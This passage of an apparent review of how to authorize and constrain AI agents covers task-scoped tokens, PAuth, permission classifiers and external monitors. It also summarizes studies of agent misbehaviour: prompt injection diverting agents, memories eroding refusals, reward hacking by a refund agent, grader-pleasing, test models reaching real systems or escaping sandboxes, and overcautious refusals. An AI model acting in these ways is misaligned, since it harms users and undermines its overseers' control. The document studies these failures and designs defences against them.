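The draft reports no experiments, but *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested a simpler form of task-scoped token in 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. In each, a small language model received an ordinary task and then read text meant to divert it, for example by telling it to delete a report that it was supposed to summarize. Hagverdiyev recorded the model's next request and submitted it unchanged under a broad token and under three kinds of task-scoped authorization, so that any difference came from the authorization and not from variation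 in the model's choices.

With the broad token, the service carried out a harmful request in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases, depending on which of five models sent it. With task-scoped authorization, it carried out no harmful requests and refused none that the task allowed. The narrower permissions stopped requests outside the task from taking effect, but they didn't make the models any harder to fool. The models sent such requests in 2,054 of 6,374 valid decisions.

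This is good evidence that a correct list of permissions limits the damage, at least from the kinds of overreach in these scenarios. But Hagverdiyev supplied the list for each scenario, so the experiment didn't test turning a task into permissions. *open world oauth still needs mission shaping*, a blog post about OAuth for agents, treats that as the harder problem, especially when the agent must use unfamiliar tools.

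### PAuth

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes authorizing exact operations instead of kinds of action. If a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, OAuth gives the agent permission to make transfers, which covers any amount to anyone. Narrower permissions, such as "transfers up to $500", don't solve this. The right amount may also depend on something the agent has yet to look up. In the paper's system, PAuth, each service independently determines which calls the task implies.

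Suppose a user asks the agent to pay off a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. The user signs the text of the task so that the agent can't change it, and both banks receive a copy. Then PAuth takes these steps:

1. A language model at Chase translates the task into a short program in a restricted language.
2. Conventional code extracts the one call that Chase should expect: a transfer to Citi of the balance divided by four, on condition that the balance is over $1,000. Sharma and colleagues call this a *natural-language slice*.
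3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed *envelope*, which records the number and where it came from.
4. The agent requests a payment and attaches the envelope. Chase checks the signature and the condition, divides 1,200 by 4, and accepts the payment only if it is for $300 and goes to Citi.

If the agent asks to pay $301, or to send the $300 to someone called John, Chase checks with the user. Only the first step relies on a language model, which sees the task and the tool descriptions but no web pages or emails. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page can therefore mislead the agent but not that model.

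Sharma and colleagues evaluated PAuth with tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office jobs for testing agents' security. *PAuth*, apparently an earlier version of the paper, reported that every normal task ran without extra permissions and every attack triggered a warning. The later version has 100 tasks, including five new shopping tasks, and 634 calls that depart from them by changing an amount or recipient, using an unnecessary tool or skipping a condition. PAuth blocked all 634 calls. With the tasks' original wording, it let 71 run without consulting the user and stopped to ask about the other 29. After the researchers reworded some tasks to fill in missing details, it let all 100 run without asking.

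The 634 blocked calls are less impressive than they look, because the researchers built them not to match the slice, and an exact comparison will catch any mismatch once the slice is right. The 100 tasks are a better test of the translation, but the rewording made them easier. One original task said to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" on Slack. The reworded version gave her name, her email address and the two channels, so a person had already done much of the translating. Even if the 100 tasks had been chosen at random, finding no errors would only show, at 95% confidence, that the error rate was below about 3%. The 71 original tasks are still a strong result, and asking the user is a safe way to handle the rest.

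PAuth suits tasks whose steps a user could write down in advance. "Find out why the test fails" isn't such a task, because what the agent should read next depends on what it has just read. PAuth treats any value that requires a language model's judgment as unpredictable, so each such step would require asking the user. Sharma and colleagues suggest that agents should work out the details first and then submit a fuller task for a single approval. That helps with a trip or a purchase, but not with a diagnosis, because the agent would have to do the diagnosis to work out its details.

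### Predicting which permissions a task needs

A coarser approach predicts only the kinds of permission a task requires. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests this approach on a set of 600 tasks built in July 2026. A language model wrote requests that employees in six departments of a fictional software company might send to an agent. In a separate pass, a model labeled each request with the minimum it needed from a list of 15 permissions, such as reading a database, running code or sending external email. Tasks typically needed two to four permissions.

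Even the right answers were hard to determine. An expert labeled 60 of the tasks without seeing the model's choices, and disagreed with the model on 20. After reviewing these, the expert decided that their own labels were wrong in 10 cases and the model's in 8, and that 2 cases were ambiguous. This is a weak check because only one person did the review, but it suggests that a careful person translating tasks into permissions would also make mistakes.

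Noyan proposes three layers, all of which must allow a permission before the agent gets it. The first is a fixed limit on permissions for each department. The second is a classifier that reads the task and predicts which permissions it needs. The third is a set of rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading the company database and making web requests.

The first ceilings were too low for 46 of the generated tasks. Most of these were plausible jobs that the policy hadn't allowed for, such as engineers reading external email. After Noyan revised the policy and generated the tasks again, only 3 exceeded a ceiling. A company could use the same method to find gaps in its own policy before deploying an agent.

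In September, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compared three classifiers on 100 of the tasks. The first used word frequencies. The second was RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained on the other 500 tasks. The third was Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples.

| Classifier | Tasks with at least one excess permission | Tasks missing at least one needed permission |
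|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

Lowering the confidence the classifier needs before it grants a permission mostly trades missing permissions for excess ones. At its strictest setting, RoBERTa-large left 27% of tasks without a permission they needed. At its loosest, that fell to 16%, but 41% of tasks had an excess permission. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a needed permission and reach a precision of at least 0.90. Precision here is the share of granted permissions that are needed, averaged over the types of permission. No setting of either language model met both requirements.

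These rates can look bad even when the classifier is right about nearly every permission. Suppose it grants each needed permission with probability 0.95, independently of the others. A task that needs four permissions gets them all with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. With ten, the chance falls to about 60%. For 95% of four-permission tasks to get everything, the classifier would have to grant each needed permission about 98.7% of the time. Real errors probably cluster in confusingly worded tasks, which would leave more tasks with everything they need than this calculation implies.

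The layers contributed very different amounts. Noyan weighted riskier permissions more heavily and measured how much of the total weight each layer removed, compared with granting all 15 permissions for every task. The department ceilings alone removed 27.9%, and adding RoBERTa-large raised this to 84.4%. The score also rises when a layer removes permissions that a task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. It is meaningful only alongside the missing-permission rate, which was 23% for the combined system.

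The rules against combinations added nothing, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. When Noyan removed the classifier to simulate an attacker bypassing it, the rules reduced the risk-weighted ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%. They also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. A department's ceiling may include two permissions that few of its tasks use together, and a rule applied to the whole ceiling can't distinguish those tasks from the rest. Noyan therefore recommends applying these rules while the agent works, when the system can detect which permissions the agent uses.

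A stronger model than Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, might make fewer mistakes, but Noyan expects little benefit from better classifiers because the permissions are too coarse. Permission to read the database covers both a harmless product list and customers' private records. Splitting that permission would let the classifier grant access to one without the other, but the classifier would then have more decisions to make and could make more mistakes.

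### When the translator is wrong or misled

A translator may misread an honest request, or an attacker may influence the request. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too many permissions if someone has tampered with the task's description. All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the evaluation can't measure how often this would happen. The department's ceiling would still limit an attacker who succeeded, but the ceilings alone left 72% of the risk-weighted permissions in place.

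PAuth handles honest mistakes better. It refuses anything the slice doesn't cover, so a bad translation will usually block a legitimate payment and lead to a question. A wrong payment would go through only if the translation produced the same wrong amount and recipient as the agent's request, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

But it could happen through the wording of the task. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a report to the third address in a contacts file. PAuth can't predict that address, so the agent may look it up and submit a reworded task with the address highlighted for the user to confirm. If an attacker has edited the file, the reworded task contains the attacker's address, and every later check will enforce that address. Sharma and colleagues assume that users carefully review each task before submitting it, but most participants in the *Options, Not Clicks* study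 said they didn't read permission prompts that carefully.

McGuinness also relies on a person to catch a bad translation. People should pay more attention to one approval per task than to dozens of prompts during the task, and showing the derived permissions gives the approver a chance to notice something odd. But a long list of resources and actions is hard to check against a goal. A finance manager may see "journal-entries.write" on the list without realizing which accounts it covers. It would be safer to also have someone who knows the systems set a ceiling on the permissions, to limit the harm from an approver's mistake.

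### When the approval no longer fits

Even a correct translation covers only what the task seemed to need at the start. Noyan gives the example of an agent that investigates a fault in a live service. At first, the agent seems to need only the fault ticket. The ticket leads to a code repository, and then the agent has to run the code to reproduce the fault. A classifier that reads only the original request must either leave out the later permissions and interrupt the work, or grant them all in case they are needed.

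For work like this, McGuinness suggests limits that apply whatever the agent finds. A server that can't list a customer's invoices in advance can still restrict the agent to that customer's records, to read-only access unless a write action is specifically named, and to a maximum amount. The coding agent's permissions could cover any file in the billing repository but no other repository. This avoids many interruptions, but if the cause is in the second repository, the agent still has to ask for wider authority.

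An approval can also outlast the need for it. The invoice mission in the draft's example runs until December 31. If the finance team finishes the job by hand in November, the agent can keep getting tokens until the mission expires or someone revokes it. McGuinness recommends a separate, narrow mission for each task, which at least limits what a forgotten one can do. A short expiry date also helps but requires more renewals. Neither measure detects changes in the agent, because the mission record identifies it by a client ID that can stay the same while the agent's skills change.

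### Seeing a tool and being allowed to use it

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which a server gives the agent a list of the tools it offers. The list shows which tools the agent can ask to use, but it doesn't settle whether a particular use is allowed. For example, it could be appropriate for an agent to use a messaging tool to send a note to a colleague, but not to send a customer's billing records.

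Under the draft, the server authorizes a tool by naming it as a permitted action. The server can also limit how the agent uses the tool, such as by setting a maximum amount or the domain to which the agent may send messages. Separate software has to check the details of each call against those limits. Without that software, permission to use a tool may in practice be permission to use it for anything. PAuth has less of this problem because each service checks the details of the call against the task before acting.

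The draft also doesn't include a check that a tool still does what it did when the person approved the mission. If the coding agent replaces its local test routine with the online one under the same name on the same server, the mission still covers the online routine. The developer could prevent this by recording a fingerprint of the tool's code and requiring a new approval when the fingerprint changes, but an outside provider may change its tool without sharing the code.

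### New methods need new permissions

None of these experiments studied an agent that learned. Hagverdiyev's models stayed fixed, Sharma and colleagues replayed normal runs and added their own calls, and Noyan tested classifiers on task descriptions without running an agent.

The results on enforcement should mostly apply to an agent that learns, because a service that checks a request against a token or a slice gives the same result however the agent came to make the request. The results on translation may not apply, because the permissions a task needs depend on the method as well as the task. Noyan's classifier takes only the request as input, so it would predict the same permissions before and after the agent learned a new method. Similarly, if an agent using PAuth finds another tool that achieves the same result, its calls no longer match the slice and the user has to approve them.

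A company could retrain the classifier on records of the agent's recent work. This would take little compute, since training RoBERTa-large took about fourteen minutes on a single graphics processor. But if the agent had been using the network for every diagnosis out of habit, the classifier would learn to predict that diagnoses require the network. The agent's habits would then determine its permissions, unless someone first checked which of the permissions it had used were necessary for the tasks.

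## Does an agent keep to its purpose as it learns?

A correct list of permissions may still let the coding agent delete the test that revealed the fault, so the developer also relies on the agent to understand the mission's purpose. Mission command assumes that a subordinate continues to understand and share that purpose. In most experiments so far, agents that learned from their own work became less reliable at keeping to it, though newer models vary widely.

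### Which principles a machine can meet

In a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army, Bunker assessed the principles of mission command for armed robots. Hepworth and colleagues revised that assessment in light of their story about the vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier.

Bunker thought that a machine could accept risk but couldn't take part in mutual trust, and Hepworth and colleagues agree. On the other four principles they compared (shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative), Bunker answered "yes and no". Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes" to all four, but add that the machine's understanding is only functional and that its initiative has to stay within bounds.

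Mutual trust fails because it has to rest on shared experience and a machine can't trust its commander, even if the commander gains confidence in the machine. The "yes and no" answers mostly depend on how complicated the situation is. A commander's intent can set bounds on what a machine does, but in the confusion of battle it may be unclear what the intent requires. Simple orders translate well, while broad missions contain implied tasks that require wider knowledge. Initiative becomes riskier in complex surroundings because the machine is more likely to misread or overstep the commander's intent.

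Hepworth and colleagues upgrade these answers because a machine can have a working model of the mission and its limits, and can combine basic actions into a plan that nobody programmed. But their evidence is a story in which they decided what the vehicle would do. They also acknowledge that researchers have measured how well people understand machines, but not how well machines understand a mission. They don't ask whether a "yes" would still hold after the vehicle had learned from a hundred evacuations.

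Even without lasting learning, an agent may follow a purpose less well than a precise rule. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) checked whether an agent that helps people reflect followed its instructions in conversation. The agent followed only rules that someone could grade, and not all of those. It asked several questions at once in about 40% of its turns, although one version of its instructions told it to ask one at a time. It followed none of the rules about its general manner, such as not being overly agreeable, and it strayed further as sessions went on. A purpose such as "Find out what the team needs to know" is more like a rule about manner than a rule about how many questions to ask.

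### What an agent learns from its notes

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use *misevolution* to mean harmful change in an agent's behavior that results from its own learning, without an attacker. They looked for it in agents that changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow.

The largest drop in refusals came from memory. A coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on a standard set of software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it found, with no change to the model's weights. Shao and colleagues then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt. Adding the strategies cut its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of requests it fulfilled from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases with the strategies, it presumably tried and failed.

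A test with a customer-service agent comes closer to measuring whether an agent keeps to its mission than tests of refusing harmful requests do. The agent went through 100 rounds with simulated customers and remembered the results. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test queries. Its behavior stayed steady until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Shao and colleagues call this *deployment-time reward hacking*, meaning that the agent repeats whatever has scored well, even when that conflicts with what the user or the company wants.

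To compare more models, the researchers wrote the memories themselves, for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one case, the agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user with a gunshot wound. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases. None did so without the memories. Because the researchers designed the memories to make the shortcut tempting, these figures measure how easily misleading memories sway a model, not how often ordinary work produces them.

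### Changes to weights, workflow and tools

Changes to weights caused damage more gradually. Models that invented coding problems and trained themselves on the solutions became steadily less safe over 200 training steps, even when the problems contained nothing openly harmful. Another agent, which trained itself to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites. A developer who watches for a slow decline might still miss a sudden one like the refund agent's.

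In the workflow experiment, a program rearranged a coding agent's steps to improve its scores on programming problems. After 20 rounds, the best workflow made three independent attempts and combined them in a final step. With this workflow, the agent refused 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3%, and fulfilled 83.1%, up from 54.4%. The final step could favor more detailed answers, which may be more dangerous when the request is harmful.

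The tool results show serious failures but are weaker evidence of drift, because the agents may have been just as careless before they learned anything. In 25 pairs of tasks, agents wrote a tool for one job and then faced a similar but more sensitive job. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second jobs ended unsafely. When offered public software with hidden malicious code, no model rejected more than 7.3% of the 371 samples.

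### Lessons from harmless work

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose saved experience came only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household. They tested seven models, again without changing the weights. All seven carried out more harmful requests afterward on each of three safety tests. On a set of harmful browser tasks, the share of tasks GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's share rose from 17% to 23%.

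A longer prompt can make a model less reliable whatever the prompt contains, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful browser tasks originally, 38% with the extra instructions, and 51% with the saved experience. The content of the experience therefore caused most of the increase. Giving GPT-4o more saved examples at a time made it worse, and no model recovered by itself as the runs continued.

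Zhao and colleagues explain that notes on successful work describe how to get things done and rarely mention when to stop. They read the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and most fitted this explanation. In some others, the agent had previously failed because it got its output format wrong, and the notes fixed that. These made up 38.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's cases in the household test. The agent had looked safe in those cases only because of its formatting errors, so the rise in harmful actions overstates how much more willing it became to take them.

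The coding agent could pick up a similar habit. If its notes describe a hundred repairs that all ended with a change to the code, it may be inclined to change the code even when its mission is only to diagnose a problem. Zhao and colleagues didn't test such missions, but their explanation predicts this mistake.

### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and most of the other models in these experiments date from 2025. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the memory test with 11 newer models in version 1.5 of their risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in February. Several researchers worked on both studies, so this wasn't an independent replication. The table gives the average share of unsafe responses across the four fields for five of the models. The last column shows the results when the prompt included a safety reminder.

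| Model | Without memories | With memories | With memories and a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 62.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 77.5% | 37.5% |
| Grok 4 | 12.5% | 75% | 57.5% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 12.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

The averages hide large differences between fields. With memories, GPT-5.2 responded unsafely to every customer-service query and to none of the finance queries.

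Claude Sonnet 4.5's result is the most encouraging in this literature, but even if the 40 cases had been a random sample, a clean record would show only that its true failure rate was below about 7%, at 95% confidence. The same model became less safe in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. It seems to have been less affected by memories of misleading ratings than by ordinary successful work. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released more capable models since, so these figures may not describe the agents people use now.

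### How much a remedy repairs

Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. The share of harmful requests it fulfilled fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, and refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. A similar instruction reduced harmful shortcuts in the other memory test from an average of 71.8% to 51.4%. Both are worthwhile improvements for a sentence or two of text, but neither instruction fully restored the agents' original behavior.

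Other repairs had mixed results. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%. A safety instruction in the rearranged workflow reduced the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 83.1% to 77.5%. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a warning about malicious software reduced how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it from 86% to 3%, but Kimi K2's rate only fell from 88% to 87%. The warning did not change how often Claude reused its own unsafe tools, which remained at 40% of cases.

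An agent can also save examples of refusing. Zhao and colleagues found that this prevented most of the rise in harmful actions, even when the memory also held examples of harmful tasks the agent had carried out. But the agent completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026), a study of trained agents, warns against treating a low violation score as evidence of control when the agent achieved it by refusing useful work. A mission's purpose includes getting the job done, so an agent that refuses a permitted step also departs from that purpose.

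### Teaching an agent its operator's rule

An operator might teach the agent the reasons behind its limits, instead of repairing drift afterward, so that it can apply them to situations nobody listed. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Governed Individuation* with 14 scenarios. In most of them, a robot had to choose an action and some actions were off limits. A small language model read records of earlier refusals and wrote a general rule to explain them. The researchers then gave the model its rule in scenarios with forbidden actions it hadn't seen, and counted how often it proposed one of them.

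| What the model received | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.9% | 42.9% | 55.4% |
| The rule it had worked out | 0% | 26.4% | 42.9% |
| A rule written by a person | 0% | 28.6% | 42.9% |
| The refusals with their reasons mixed up | 0% | 21.8% | 27.9% |
| A rule from a different kind of task | 14.3% | 28.6% | 42.9% |

If the models had understood the operator's rule, it should have worked better than the scrambled version. It never did, and on two of the models it did worse. Qin and colleagues had only seven unseen scenarios, and when they compared results scenario by scenario, even the improvement over no rule wasn't statistically significant.

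The scrambled version still contained useful information, because it preserved the kinds of action the operator had refused. The models could have learned to avoid those kinds of action without learning why. In a shorter paper, Qin and colleagues exaggerate when they describe this control as "carrying no usable content".

A follow-up test added permitted actions that resembled forbidden ones, such as reading a public configuration file instead of a secret one. Mistral-7B broke the limits 11% of the time with its own rule and 86% of the time without one. But the rule also led it to refuse 26% of the permitted actions, while a general instruction to be careful led it to refuse none. Qin and colleagues conclude that the rule made the model more cautious but no better at telling permitted actions from forbidden ones.

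When software decisions replaced the robot, the models broke few limits to begin with. The real rule did help Mistral-7B, cutting its violations from 14% to zero, while the scrambled version left them at 14%. How much a specific rule helps therefore seems to depend on the model and the kind of work.

In the follow-up test, two frontier models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, took no forbidden action and refused no permitted one, with or without a rule. Unlike the small models, they weren't overcautious. The rule made no difference because they already acted as the operator wanted. Qin and colleagues object that such a model is following its own habits, which the operator didn't write and can't inspect. That could matter when an operator wants something unusual, such as leaving alone any file that a colleague edited this week. The test can't show whether the models would learn a rule like that,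 since they had perfect scores before anyone taught them a rule.

### Pleasing the grader

A language model trained by reinforcement learning gets its reward from a grader that scores its work. If the grader always rewards what users want, a model that tries to please the grader looks exactly like one that tries to help users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run to the right.

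To separate the two aims, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained each version on invented documents to make it believe that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. They then measured whose wishes each version followed. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more often.

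All of this learning happened before release, and a finished product would normally also get safety training. The result is most relevant to products such as Cursor's Composer, whose weights the company keeps adjusting based on users' reactions. A model graded on those reactions could learn to produce work that users accept at first glance, much as the refund agent learned to produce high ratings. Højmark and colleagues didn't test this, and Cursor tests each version before shipping it, which may catch some of the problem.

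### Two cases that didn't involve learning after deployment

An agent can also misjudge its mission without learning anything after release. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests. In September, an Anthropic assessment covered a fourth case. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

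Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's original search missed the fourth case and that a much wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently.

The testers' instructions rested on a false assumption, and disciplined initiative is meant for such situations. A good subordinate who noticed signs that the targets were real would have stopped and reported what they saw. The models carried out the task literally and failed to serve its purpose, which was to test them without harming anyone.

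In the other case, as Anthropic notes, OpenAI had reported nine days before Anthropic's first disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Both cases arose in testing, so neither is evidence of what learning after deployment does to an agent.

### The case for relying on the agent's judgment

The best argument for mission command is that these problems may shrink as models improve. Understanding what a person wants is a skill, and the frontier models in the rule-teaching test handled both forbidden and permitted actions perfectly. General ability isn't enough, though, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored every misleading memory and GPT-5.2, a model of about the same age, didn't. The difference also suggests that such drift isn't inevitable and that developers may be able to train models to resist it.

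Learning can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and allowed them to rewrite the file containing their own core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 attacks on each. All four resisted better than before. Successful attacks on Qwen3-32B fell from 16 to 10, and those on DeepSeek-V3.2 from 7 to 4. These results depend on a single rewritten file, and a large share of the posts on Moltbook were about security, so an agent that read about something else might have learned less useful lessons.

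Harmful drift may also be easier to correct in an agent than in a person such as an army officer, because a developer can read the agent's notes and delete the bad ones. In the experiments that didn't change the model's weights, clearing the memory would restore the original agent, but it would also erase anything useful the agent had learned.

But somebody has to notice the drift before they can correct it, and the usual signs of success may be misleading. The refund agent earned high ratings as it went wrong, and its notes would have looked like a record of satisfied customers. On present evidence, it is reasonable to let a learning agent use its judgment where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, but it is much harder to justify relying on that judgment alone to keep the agent away from a release server.

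### An experiment that would help decide

None of these studies followed a current frontier model through months of real missions. A better experiment would give one copy of such a model a long series of missions and let it keep its notes and skills. A second copy would start each mission fresh, and a third would carry notes of the same length from unrelated work. All three would periodically face the same new missions, in which the methods that had earned good ratings conflicted with the stated purpose.

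Some of these missions should include an unusual rule that the model wouldn't follow by default. Others should require a step that looks risky but is allowed, so that an agent couldn't do well by refusing everything. The judges shouldn't know which copy they are assessing. The researchers would need about 435 test missions for each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 10% in the share of missions where the agent departs from its purpose. That is roughly eleven times the number of cases in the memory tests.

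Before each test mission, the agent should also explain what the purpose requires in that situation. If its explanations get worse as it learns, it is losing its understanding of the purpose, and clearer orders might help. If it explains the purpose correctly but still takes the shortcut, clearer orders probably won't help, and the developer will need limits that don't depend on the agent's cooperation. If the learning copy gets better at its work and departs from the purpose no more often than the fresh copy, developers would have good reason to give agents more of the freedom officers have under mission command.

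## Does a permission survive a change in the agent?

By the time the coding agent finishes its diagnosis, it may have saved notes, rewritten a test routine and started running on a different model. It could hardly do the job if each of these changes cancelled its permissions. But if none did, an agent that had learned something harmful would keep everything the developer granted it before the change. Zhang and Zhang use the term *authorization continuity* for the problem of deciding when an existing grant still holds after a change and how much authority it then carries.

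They propose two limits, fixed when the developer issues the grant. Shajari would instead reassess the agent's authority after any significant change, using the evidence about it that still applies.

### The ceiling and the transition envelope

In Zhang and Zhang's model, a grant has three parts. The *ceiling*, *B*, is the set of all effects the grant can ever allow. The *active authority*, *P*, is the set of effects the agent may currently cause, and it starts as all or part of *B*. The *transition envelope* lists the kinds of change that the grant survives. An *external monitor*, a program the agent can't alter, stores the grant and checks each protected action before it takes effect.

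As the work goes on, the software that runs the agent proposes a new active authority to suit the task. The monitor then applies what Zhang and Zhang call a clamp:

> P = P_proposed ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means that the monitor keeps only the effects in both sets. If the proposal is to read the repository and send results to an online service, and *B* includes reading but not sending, then *P* includes only reading. The agent can give up authority at any time. To regain it, or to use more of *B* than before, it needs evidence of a kind the grant specifies. Only a new grant from the user can change *B*.

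The monitor can't allow whatever the task seems to need, because the agent's own plans determine what that is. Suppose a malicious web page leads the agent to save a rule that test results must go to an online service. Every later plan will include sending data. If the monitor allowed whatever those plans required, the attacker would have widened the agent's permissions with one sentence.

The envelope lists the kinds of change the agent can undergo without having its grant suspended. The monitor gives each change it observes a label, such as "new tool" or "start of release work". If any label given since the developer issued the grant is not on the list, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is well within *B*.

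Zhang and Zhang keep these two limits separate because the ceiling restricts what can happen under the grant, while the envelope restricts which agent may use it and in what situation. Switching to another company's model may leave every permission as it was, but the developer never agreed to let that model use them. An expected change, such as a new test routine, may call for an effect outside *B*, in which case the monitor removes the extra effect and the work can continue.

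The envelope also has to stay fixed when *P* changes. If it shrank whenever the agent gave up authority, a previously acceptable change could become unacceptable, and the agent would lose its grant because it gave up a permission it didn't need. The monitor considers every label since the start, so undoing a forbidden change doesn't restore the grant. This is strict because an agent that deletes a bad rule may already have written other notes influenced by it.

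### The coding agent's grant as sets

Suppose the developer issues this grant for the diagnosis:

> B = {read the repository, run local tests, download packages, edit a private copy}
>
> P at the start = B
>
> Envelope = {changed test routine, new note about this repository}

The table shows how the monitor would treat six changes, each starting from the original grant. It shortens the effects to "read", "test", "download" and "edit".

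| Change | In the envelope? | Proposed authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a faster local test routine | Yes | {read, test, download, edit} | The grant continues unchanged |
| The agent writes a routine that needs no downloads | Yes | {read, test, edit} | The grant continues and *P* narrows to {read, test, edit} |
| The agent adopts a routine that sends results to an online service | Yes | {read, test, download, edit, send} | The grant continues, but the clamp removes "send" |
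| The agent saves a tool's output as a standing rule for all its work | No | {read, test, download, edit} | The monitor suspends the grant |
| The harness switches to another company's model | No | {read, test, download, edit} | The monitor suspends the grant |
| The task moves from diagnosis to release | No | {read, release} | The monitor suspends the grant |

A system that checked only effects would not react to the saved rule or the new model, since neither requires a new permission. It would block the release, because "release" isn't in *B*, but the agent could keep using the diagnosis permissions for other release work, such as editing the release notes in its private copy.

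The developer can influence what happens with the online routine by wording the envelope differently. If the envelope includes "changed test routine", the agent can adopt the routine but can't send anything, so it will probably have to go back to a local one. If the envelope covered only routines that run locally, the monitor would suspend the grant and the developer would hear about the online service. The broader wording interrupts the developer less, but it is safe here only because the ceiling excludes sending.

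A narrow envelope can require the developer to step in often. Suppose an agent makes 30 changes during a mission, and each independently has a 98% chance of staying within the envelope. The grant would last the whole mission with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so the developer would have to step in on about 45% of such missions.

### The non-amplification theorem

Zhang and Zhang prove that no change in an agent can extend its effects beyond the ceilings that the user has issued. For an action *a*, let Req(*a*) be the set of protected effects that the monitor has verified the action requests. Let Eff(*S*, *a*) be the set of effects it actually has when the agent and its surroundings are in state *S*. The two can differ, since a changed tool may do more than its name suggests. The theorem has four premises:

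- Every protected effect has to pass through the monitor.
- Whenever the monitor allows an action, Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*), where ⊆ means "lies within".
- All active authority, including any that the agent has passed to a subagent, lies within a ceiling issued by the user.
- The agent can't control the monitor.

The monitor allows an action only if Req(*a*) lies within *P*, and the clamp keeps *P* within *B*. Therefore:

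> Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

This holds for every protected effect by the first premise, so the proof is complete. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's weights, notes or skills, so it also covers future versions of the agent.

The proof is short because most of the difficulty lies in satisfying its premises. The second premise is especially hard to satisfy for a tool like Git, which can start other programs. Zhang and Zhang suggest several ways to do it, such as intercepting a program's calls to the operating system or routing every tool through a proxy. If an agent may run arbitrary commands, nobody can calculate exactly what it could bring about, because no general procedure can predict what every program will do. A monitor therefore has to overestimate what the agent could bring about, which is safe but means it will sometimes refuse harmless actions.

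The proof doesn't use the envelope, so even if a reckless agent took over the grant, its effects would still lie within *B*. Like any limit on permissions, the ceiling can't ensure that an action serves the mission. If the developer puts every possible effect in *B*, the theorem remains true but offers no protection.

The theorem also doesn't stop information from leaking through effects that are each allowed. Preventing that requires labels like those in Agent libOS. Zhang and Zhang require each action to fit within a single grant, but an agent with one grant to read customer records and another to send email could still read the records and then email them.

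### Six classes of change

To decide what belongs in an envelope, a developer needs to know which changes could make a grant out of date. Zhang and Zhang describe six classes:

| Class | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new model, instruction, skill or lasting memory | Assess the agent again and continue only if the envelope covers the change |
| Capability | A new tool or credential, or new code behind an old tool | Work out again what the agent can do, then narrow its authority or ask for a new grant |
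| Delegation | A new subagent, or a different model in an existing one | Give the subagent only what its part of the task requires |
| Task or phase | A move from testing to release, or from drafting an email to sending it | Use separate authority for each phase, with an explicit gate between them |
| Trust context | Text from a web page becomes a lasting instruction | Record its source, restrict what the agent may save and review it before high-impact actions |
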